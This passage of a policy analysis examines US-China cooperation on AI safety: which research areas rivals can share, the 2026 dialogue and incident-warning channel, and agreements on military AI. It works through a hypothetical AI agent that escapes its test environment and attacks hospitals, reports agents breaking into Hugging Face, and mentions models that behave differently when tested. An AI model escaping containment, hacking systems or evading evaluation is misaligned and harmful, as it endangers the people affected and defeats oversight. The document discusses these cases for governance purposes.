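Bucknall and colleagues try to identify which safety questions rivals can discuss without strengthening each other. They ask whether a proposed cooperation would advance AI capabilities everywhere (including dangerous ones), help the rival more than the country sharing the knowledge, expose other national secrets, or give someone an opportunity for sabotage or misuse.

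The paper then applies these questions to four areas of research. Verification means checking claims about an AI system or the computers it runs on. Protocols are agreed procedures and standards. Infrastructure covers shared computers and software for safety research. Evaluations test what models can do and how safely they behave.

| Area | Makes AI more capable everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Allows sabotage or misuse |
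|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are the least likely to strengthen a rival because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. Governments could agree on how a developer should report an accident, or on what a company's safety policy should contain, without anyone needing access to a model. The main danger is political, since countries have used international standards to favour their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues mention Chinese efforts to do this through the International Telecommunication Union, but consider them the exception.

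Verification is relatively safe because it tests a claim instead of looking for new information. Checking a developer's statement that it trained a model on a particular dataset need not reveal anything else, whereas finding out what data it used could reveal a great deal. But inspectors who count the chips in a data centre may also see its security systems. A rival that helps to design the checking equipment could also build in a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such equipment in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws in it.

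Chinese researchers have shown interest in the same approach. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong calls on scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to work out how independent checks could avoid exposing model weights or trade secrets.

Shared infrastructure is riskier because people can use it for almost anything. A computing cluster built for safety experiments could also train a dangerous model. Shared testing software is much less of a concern. Britain and Singapore have each built some, which the network of AI safety institutes used in a joint exercise.

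Rivals can't easily discuss evaluations without strengthening each other, because testers try to find the most a model can do. A technique that draws out more of a model's abilities in a test can also improve its performance elsewhere. For instance, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some products. Sharing tests for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks poses a further problem, because good questions draw on expert knowledge and could show a weapons programme how close its own model is to being useful.

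These ratings probably make the areas look more different than they are. Protocols and verification score well partly because Bucknall and colleagues assume governments would avoid the sensitive parts. Evaluations also have safe parts, such as testing whether a model makes biased or false statements. A host planning a summit session would therefore learn more from applying the four questions to a specific topic than from looking up the rating for its general area.

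Some of this exchange already happens without governments. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers and stayed ahead through 2022, the last year with complete data. But most American work on AI safety has no foreign co-author, and the figures end before the summits began. They show that scientists were willing to work together, but they cover only published papers, the knowledge a rival could most easily have got without collaborating.

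### What do the two countries already agree on?

Talks on a topic that is safe to discuss can still fail to produce agreement, because the two governments want different things. Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common ground by comparing 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. These included regulations, standards, company white papers and the reports that developers publish with new models. They collected the documents in April 2024, and most dated from 2023 or later.

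Researchers fluent in both languages read each document line by line and labelled passages by the risk or form of governance discussed, using a modified version of a Georgetown University classification. This produced 430 passages, 241 of them Chinese. Two of the researchers then separately judged how well the countries' positions matched on each subject and settled disagreements by discussion. "Strong" overlap meant that nearly all the material agreed, "moderate" meant that there was agreement but also important differences, and "weak" meant that most of the material differed. The researchers did not calculate how often these two agreed, so it is hard to know whether another team would have given the same grades.

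| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting outside groups |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on data and computing power; liability; trial schemes |

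Both countries agree most strongly on fairly ordinary matters. They want AI products to work reliably and users to understand what they are using. These shared goals are a reasonable basis for product standards but have little to do with catastrophic risks.

American and Chinese discussions of dangerous capabilities could use similar words for different concerns. The American documents addressed whether AI would make it easier for someone to build a chemical or biological weapon. CAICT, the Chinese government research institute, tested models for information about hazardous chemicals, but as forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one draft of a safety standard and removed them from a later one.

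The comparison is now out of date. TC260 has since published its more detailed safety frameworks, so Chinese concerns have probably moved closer to American ones. But 161 of the 189 American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. Some of the overlap may therefore have been with a policy the United States no longer has.

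### Where do the two papers disagree?

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss testing models for abilities that affect national security, and how to keep those abilities from terrorists and criminals. But Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations in these fields among the riskier things to share, although they don't think governments should avoid them altogether.

The two positions are compatible if governments agree on what to test for but not on how. Washington and Beijing could both decide that no company should release a model that helps a beginner make a dangerous virus. Each could then write its own questions and test its own country's models in private. Bucknall and colleagues would call this coordination, in which governments pursue the same goal separately, rather than collaboration, in which they work together.

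Coordination protects secrets because it reveals so little, but it also leaves each government unable to check the other's results, which is a problem if it expects its rival to cheat. Better verification could reduce this conflict between secrecy and checking. Some early secure computing environments, for example, let someone run a test on a model without seeing the test data.

Loss of control may be an easier subject for joint work than weapons. At a Brookings event in October 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on how to test models that behave differently when they notice a test, and how to build test environments that contain them (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). Researchers can work on these problems without knowing how to make a pathogen, though a better test environment could also help a developer build more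 powerful agents.

Neither paper tests its conclusions on a real exchange. Bucknall and colleagues assessed the risks by reasoning, without measuring what had leaked from past cooperation, and did not try to estimate the benefits. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that the subjects two countries agree on aren't necessarily the ones most worth discussing. The papers are also not fully independent, since Saad Siddiqui is a lead author of both. He works at the Safe AI Forum, which organises dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists.

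### A worked example: reporting a serious incident

Incident reporting is a practical case for applying the criteria, since the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for it. Bucknall and colleagues include it among the protocols, the area they consider safest, but Siddiqui and colleagues found only weak overlap on disclosing information.

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that escapes from its test environment and breaks into the computers of several Chinese hospitals. This is plausible, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in a similar way in July 2026. In the hospital case, the company tells Washington, which has to decide what to tell Beijing.

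| Information | Tell the other government? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| When the attack began, which systems it reached and whether it is continuing | Yes, at once | The hospitals need this to respond |
| How to recognise and block the agent | Yes, at once | It helps defenders and reveals little about the model |
| That the attack was an accident | Yes, at once | Beijing might otherwise take it for a deliberate attack |
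| The software flaw that the agent used | Yes, but normally only with a fix | A government could use an unrepaired flaw against others |
| How the agent escaped its test environment | Later, in general terms | Other developers could avoid the same mistake |
| The model's weights, training methods and full abilities | No | The hospitals don't need them |

Such a warning would do very little to advance AI generally, because it describes a failure, not a method. It might help China slightly by revealing what an unreleased American AI system can do. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, that kind of knowledge can make the race more dangerous. Washington could limit what it reveals by not naming the system.

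Beijing's reply might expose more than the warning did. If Chinese officials explained which defences had failed, they would show a rival how to attack hospitals. They could instead confirm receipt and ask for whatever else they needed.

A government might also misuse the channel by sending a false warning to see how the other responds, or by describing a deliberate attack as an accident. So neither side should run software that the other supplies, or treat a warning as proof that the sender is innocent.

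In this example the hospitals gain most, because they can stop the attack sooner. The United States gains too, since it is less likely to face retaliation for something it didn't intend. Other countries benefit if the warning leads to a fix for software they also use. None of this gives either government much advantage over the other.

A harder problem is that governments may report only what they expect the other side to discover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that admitting an incident does a government 2 units of harm through embarrassment, while staying silent does 10 units if its rival finds out and assumes the worst. Reporting is then the better choice only if the chance of discovery is above 20%. For an attack on foreign hospitals, that chance might be 60%, so silence has an expected harm of 6 and the government would report. For an agent that escaped but never left its developer's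 network, the chance might be 5%, so silence has an expected harm of only 0.5 and the government would say nothing.

The system would therefore leave out many near misses, which could teach other developers as much as incidents that hurt people. Some scientists want to make reporting compulsory for this reason. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which has 420 signatories, calls for an international body to record every security incident in which an AI system escapes containment, and for the reports to become public eventually.

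Governments would also have to agree on what counts as an incident. A Chinese official might include a chatbot that spreads banned political views, because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. A definition based on effects, such as unauthorised access to computers in another country, would avoid most of that disagreement. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed starting with "selective sharing", in which the two governments would exchange limited information about particular incidents, including ones already in the news, before negotiating detailed disclosure rules.

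### What have scientists from both sides recommended?

Unofficial dialogues let people try out such ideas before a government has to defend them. The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao founded them with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* describes the first four meetings, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) covers the fifth.

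| Place | Date | Main recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | October 2023 | Coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | A ban on developing AI that can copy or improve itself, seek power, deceive its creators, or enable weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Treat AI safety as a global public good, with emergency agreements, safety guarantees from developers and research on verification |
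| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards |
| London | 2026 (announced by 3 June) | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse by criminals and terrorists |

The early statements were mostly about AI that escapes human control. The London statement concentrated on cyberattacks, a danger that governments find easier to discuss. It warned that, on current trends, people with minimal technical skill would within a year be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states could manage before.

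Some participants could act on what they signed. Zhipu's chief executive Zhang Peng and ByteDance's head of research signed the Beijing statement, and a senior CAICT official signed in Shanghai. But the dialogues attract people who already worry about these risks, so their agreement is weak evidence that sceptical officials would accept the same text.

Singapore's government has brought together a broader group. More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to its first consensus on research priorities in 2025, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes the results of a second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026. Contributors came from 13 countries and included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance.

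The consensus recommends cooperation in "areas of mutual interest", where a competitor loses very little by sharing. Casper and Mindermann compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share information about aviation safety. They name shared incident reporting as a priority that applies to every policy area, from cyberattacks to child safety. Others include agreed risk thresholds and devices that would let companies or states prove they are keeping a promise without revealing secrets.

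These conclusions are similar to those of Bucknall and colleagues, although Casper and Mindermann are more willing to include some risk evaluations. The agreement shows that a much larger group endorsed the general approach, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Casper and Mindermann cite the Bucknall paper, which Mindermann co-wrote.

The list of contributors to the consensus may be as useful as its text. The British, Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes belong to the network that doesn't include China, but their staff worked on the consensus with experts from CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory. All of them took part as individuals. No one from CAISI, the American institute, is listed.

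### Did governments adopt any of these ideas?

In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Ya-Qin Zhang credits the dialogues with giving many governments, including China's, "a critical and credible source of references" for their policies. Zhang is assessing a project he helped found, and he doesn't name any particular law or document that drew on it.

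The Beijing red lines have the closest match in an official text. Ten weeks after the Beijing meeting, ministers in Seoul agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, and several of their examples matched the red lines. The scientists may have influenced that choice, but the ministers could also have found similar ideas elsewhere, such as in the framework for severe risks that OpenAI published in 2023. China didn't sign the Seoul statement, although its officials had reportedly been enthusiastic about the red lines in Beijing.

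TC260's framework now covers much the same dangers. But the scientists wanted governments to prohibit AI that crosses the red lines, while TC260 and the ministers in Seoul treated these dangers as risks to manage.

According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the Venice statement proposed a system of incident reporting and contingency plans. Washington and Beijing agreed on their own channel two years later, but governments have used hotlines for other dangers for decades, so they may not have needed scientists to suggest one. The evidence that the Shanghai meeting influenced policy is weaker still. China released an action plan with detailed safety proposals at the World AI Conference that month, according to *Special Edition* from Concordia AI's newsletter, but officials had presumably drafted most of it before the scientists met.

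Ideas have also passed from governments to unofficial talks. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A long-running unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts then discussed the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, according to *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*, an account from CISS, a Tsinghua research centre. The experts could discuss what the presidents' brief statement of principle would mean in practice without committing either government.

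## What have the United States and China agreed between themselves?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. According to one American official, their presidents had also agreed that people must take part in military decisions that involve AI. The evidence comes from each government's own statements and interviews, not from a document both sides signed, so it matters who described each agreement and whether the other government described it the same way.

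### What remained of the Biden-era talks?

In November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California and agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. Officials held only one session, in Geneva in May 2024. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the leaders of the American team were Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra, who has since argued Anthropic's case in the Senate.

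The two governments wanted different things from the Geneva talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes Beijing as using them partly to steady its relations with Washington, much as it had used climate talks. Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risks. This helps to explain why Washington sent experts while Beijing sent diplomats.

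*Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a study from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, calls the results "modest". The main one came in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in their accounts of the meeting. The commitment is narrow because it would still allow an AI system to analyse warnings of an attack or recommend targets. Neither side explained how the other could check that it was being kept.

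The Geneva channel ended when Biden left office, and so did Center's State Department post. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how the American side staffed the channel. The new talks therefore had to start almost from nothing.

### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May. "The two AI superpowers are going to start talking," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC, as Domino Theory reported. Bessent also promised a "protocol" for best practices. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that on 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, confirmed that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue between their governments. Neither official explained how the dialogue would work.

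Four months passed before the first meeting. In July, Reuters reported that Bessent would lead the American side. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, expected the negotiators to settle basic terms at most, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). In early September, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy called it "remarkable" that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

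On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, China's vice-premier for economic policy, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the AI dialogue now existed and might meet again in two months. The United States had also proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

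China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gave the Chinese account, describing "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges on AI during trade talks. Chinese state television reported that the commerce ministry considered this the two sides' first dialogue on AI, presumably meaning the first with the Trump administration.

Bessent and He are much more senior than the officials who met in Geneva, and each can take a proposal directly to his president. But they also negotiate tariffs with each other, which makes it harder to keep AI safety separate from trade, even if export controls are not on the agenda.

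Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the 24th, he told Trump that their countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other" in AI, and proposed that they continue their dialogue and jointly prevent misuse, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026).

The two governments announced their AI agreement with little ceremony. On 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reported that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House announced one in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China published its own list of outcomes the next day, in Xinhua's *China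 and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI was seventh of the eight items.

### How do the White House and Chinese versions differ?

The table compares the Chinese list with the fact sheet's wording, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
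| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | No such agreement on the list |

The sentences are otherwise almost identical, so officials probably negotiated a common text before each government published its version. The dialogue and the incident channel are therefore the 2026 agreements with the strongest evidence.

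Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because it makes intelligence sound "fake". If Xi did agree to use "super intelligence", the Chinese government ignored that a day later. The terminology matters little in itself, but the White House can evidently announce a shared commitment that Beijing does not repeat.

The Chinese list also included an agreement between the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) attributes the plan to both governments. The memorandum would cover military crises in general, not only those involving AI.

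### What happened in November?

On 10 November Bessent spoke in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit. He said the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue, which was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

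That would go further than the September agreement, which mentions only an exchange of views. It would also bring the talks closer to evaluations, which Bucknall and colleagues consider one of the riskier things for rivals to share. But Bessent was describing an American expectation, not something China had promised.

A Chinese account of the plans for November was more ambitious in some respects. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by 玉渊谭天, a social media account run by Chinese state television, quoted someone involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that September had left too little time for specifics. The article proposed that the two countries first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if a government fails to report one. Bessent has not publicly proposed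 deadlines or penalties. Beijing had not adopted the article's suggestions as its official position.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a brief hug at the airport and warm opening remarks. The Chinese account of the meeting does not describe how the incident channel would work.

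It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place, and there seems to have been no public announcement that it had. The Korea Times took the "next exchange" to mean the Shenzhen meeting itself, and Bessent's speech partly supports that reading. But five days after Shenzhen, a caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described the round as due in November.

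China's commerce ministry did announce that a new US-China Board of Trade had held its first meeting, by video, on 13 November. The AI dialogue may have taken place privately, or it may be late. The two presidents will have another chance to discuss it at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which both expect to attend.

### Did they agree to keep humans in military decisions?

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached an agreement about military AI, and called it one of the major achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three versions of it:

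- Humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- No "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

These versions would have quite different effects. Suppose an officer launches a swarm of drones, which then choose their own targets. The third version would allow this because a human was involved in launching the operation. The first would not, because the drones make further military decisions alone. Under the second, the answer depends on whether each strike counts as a major action. None of the versions defines "involved", which could mean anything from studying each target to approving a list of several hundred.

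According to the Chinese account of the meeting, Xi said that people should always remain in control of AI. That is compatible with Bessent's claim, but Xi has said much the same about civilian AI, so it does not confirm a military agreement. Bessent may have loosely described a real understanding, or he may have made a general remark by Xi sound more specific than it was. A matching Chinese statement would remove most of the doubt.

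The evidence for the various agreements is therefore uneven:

| Agreement or proposal | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Official AI talks (November 2023) | Both governments' statements |
| Human control of nuclear weapons use (November 2024) | Both governments' statements |
| A new AI dialogue (May 2026) | Bessent's interview, then the Chinese foreign ministry |
| Dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | Nearly identical texts, published separately |
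| Memorandum on military crisis communication (September 2026) | Both governments' statements, but only as a plan |
| Exchange of testing practices (November 2026) | Bessent's speech, as an expectation |
| Humans in military decisions (November 2026) | Bessent's interview |

### What would the incident channel need in order to work?

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the same Tsinghua centre as Xiao, told Lim and Kok that the channel could become the first US-China mechanism specifically for AI crises. Sun thinks it "doesn't require both sides to first establish strategic mutual trust", only to accept that they share some vulnerabilities. The channel would still need some practical arrangements, and the two governments have published very few.

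| Requirement | Why it matters | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold for reporting | Officials need to know which incidents count | "Serious" incidents, without a definition |
| Named staff | Someone with authority must receive a warning at any hour | No office named |
| Authentication | The receiver must know that a warning is genuine | Nothing |
| A duty to answer | The sender must know whether the warning arrived | Nothing |
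| Rules on using what is disclosed | The sender must not regret being honest | Nothing |

The White House fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it equally unclear what each side would have to tell the other. As late as 17 November, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

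A low threshold would produce so many warnings that officials might stop reading them carefully, while a high one would leave out near misses. The governments could reduce this problem by sending urgent warnings about incidents that have reached the other country and periodic summaries of the rest.

Companies also have to be part of the system, because they will usually know about an incident first. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, considers their absence a key gap. If OpenAI or DeepSeek does not tell its own government about an incident, that government has nothing to send through the channel. Companies will be more reluctant to report if they expect sanctions or a lawsuit to follow. One solution comes from American aviation, where pilots can report their own mistakes to a system that NASA runs, and the aviation regulator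 generally does not use those reports to punish them.

A less obvious drawback of a duty to answer is that it would make silence more suspicious. Suppose that an AI system of Chinese origin attacks American computers, Washington thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing ordered it, and Beijing doesn't reply when asked for an explanation. With invented numbers, if there is no duty to answer, an innocent Chinese government might stay silent 60% of the time, because officials need permission to speak, and a guilty one 80% of the time. Silence would then raise Washington's suspicion only from 30% to 36%. If a duty to answer reduced silence to 10% for an innocent government and 50% for a guilty one, silence would raise the suspicion to 68%.

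A duty to answer makes a reply much more likely, but it also makes silence more alarming. If Chinese officials accepted a strict deadline and then could not get permission to reply in time, the missed deadline could turn an accident into a confrontation. A safer rule would require immediate confirmation of receipt, which needs no political decision, and allow more time for an explanation.

### The Moscow hotline and the unanswered calls to Beijing

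Some commentators have compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The original hotline, which opened in August 1963, was a pair of encrypted teleprinter circuits rather than a telephone. Each side wrote in its own language so that translators could work from a text, and operators tested the link every hour. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had taken about half a day to reach Washington and be decoded.

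The two governments had agreed to keep the hotline working continuously and to deliver messages promptly to the head of government. The hotline had staff and authentication, but the governments did not define what counted as an emergency or promise to reply.

It still worked in its first major test, the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards the ship. He used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate, and Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt. An AI incident channel would need to do much the same, letting one side explain an event that could look like an attack and the other tell anyone else who might react to it.

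The United States and the Soviet Union set a clearer threshold for contacting each other in 1971, when they agreed to give immediate notice of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. Such an incident is easier to recognise than a dangerous failure of an AI system, but the agreement suggests that the rules for using a channel can start out vague and be made clearer later.

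America's experience with China has been worse. Lim and Kok write that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in what Washington said was a mistake. In 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on the island of Hainan, and the American embassy's calls went unanswered for hours. The two defence ministries set up a direct telephone link in 2008. But after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused to take a call from Lloyd Austin, the American defence secretary.

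The calls failed because China chose not to talk, which better equipment would not have changed. In 2023 China said openly that it had refused because the United States had not created the right atmosphere. Chinese leaders have also cut military contacts to show displeasure, as they did after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022.

An AI channel might work better. In 1999, 2001 and 2023 China was angry or embarrassed, and had little to gain from listening to an American explanation. But if an escaped American AI agent were attacking Chinese hospitals, Beijing would need to know how to stop it. A Tsinghua expert quoted in AI Safety in China's *China US launch AI dialogue* warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, which gives both sides a reason to talk quickly. Beijing would have much less reason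 to answer if a Chinese system had caused the damage.

Regular use might help too. Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking", as their title puts it, before the first AI crisis. Officials who exchange test messages and minor reports every month will at least know whom to call. But Chinese officials may still lack permission to answer in a crisis, when their leaders have been least willing to give it.

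### How did the rivalry continue alongside the talks?

The talks did not slow the competition. The American security agencies had accused Chinese companies of copying American models 12 days before Bessent met He in New York. China called the accusation "groundless". George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, thought the two sides could take up that dispute and the use of AI in weapons once they trusted each other more.

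The chip limits that the Commerce Department issued on 16 November, just before the Shenzhen meeting, cover how chips are used as well as where they go. They apply to chips in other countries' data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing hardware.

In the interview about military AI, Bessent said that remote access "has been curtailed" and that the H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy with a licence. He wanted American laboratories to keep their lead, which he saw as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He thought none of this affected the agreement on human involvement.

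That is plausible for the incident channel, which gives neither side a commercial advantage. Competition would be harder to keep out of an agreement that limited what companies could build. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, even as he agreed to the alert system, which gives warning after something goes wrong.

Soon after the Washington summit, Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, raised his usual objection to global rules in relation to the talks with China. He wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to Stan, the United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

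A trade dispute may soon test the AI safety talks again. The two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and Bessent and He are responsible for both trade and AI. If the truce collapses and the AI dialogue continues, that would be good evidence that both governments value the dialogue for its own sake.

### Do talks between two powers replace the summits?

The United States and China have already agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, which is more practical than any summit declaration both have signed. The channel gives officials a task, whereas the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations mostly describe shared concerns. Bilateral talks can also cover military AI, which the summits leave out. A government that cares only about avoiding a US-China crisis might reasonably prefer the bilateral talks to the summits.

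The arrangements between the two governments leave out most of the countries that an AI incident could harm. If an American AI agent broke into hospital computer systems in Kenya, the September agreement would not require the United States to tell the Kenyan government. South Korea, where an attacker reportedly used a Chinese model against several banks that autumn, is not part of the channel either. And if the two governments define a "serious" incident as one that threatens their own national security, they may never discuss many of the incidents that worry smaller states most.

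Some of those states have objected to this kind of arrangement more generally. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that middle powers negotiate from weakness when they deal with a dominant power one at a time, and that countries not at the table end up on the menu. The 玉渊谭天 article also called for the US-China talks to let more countries be heard, although China has a diplomatic interest in presenting itself as their defender.

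Climate diplomacy shows that talks between major powers can help or damage a larger meeting. In November 2014 the United States and China jointly announced their own climate targets, which made it easier for other governments to conclude the Paris Agreement and left them 13 months to negotiate it. Five years earlier, in the last hours of a UN conference in Copenhagen, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the main text among themselves and presented it to everyone else as a finished deal. Several smaller countries objected, and the conference only "took note" of the result.

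The Geneva summit in June 2027 could benefit in the same way as Paris. If Washington and Beijing have agreed by then on what counts as a serious AI incident, other governments could adopt the definition, object to it or ask to receive the same warnings. MacCarthy and Schonander list expansion to other countries among the issues the two governments need to settle if their talks are to go well.

A wider system would have a precedent. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could spread radiation across its borders. The United States and China both joined. The convention did not put nuclear power under international control or require countries to reveal how their reactors work. An AI version could be similarly limited, but the Trump administration would first have to accept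 that warning other countries does not mean letting them govern American AI.
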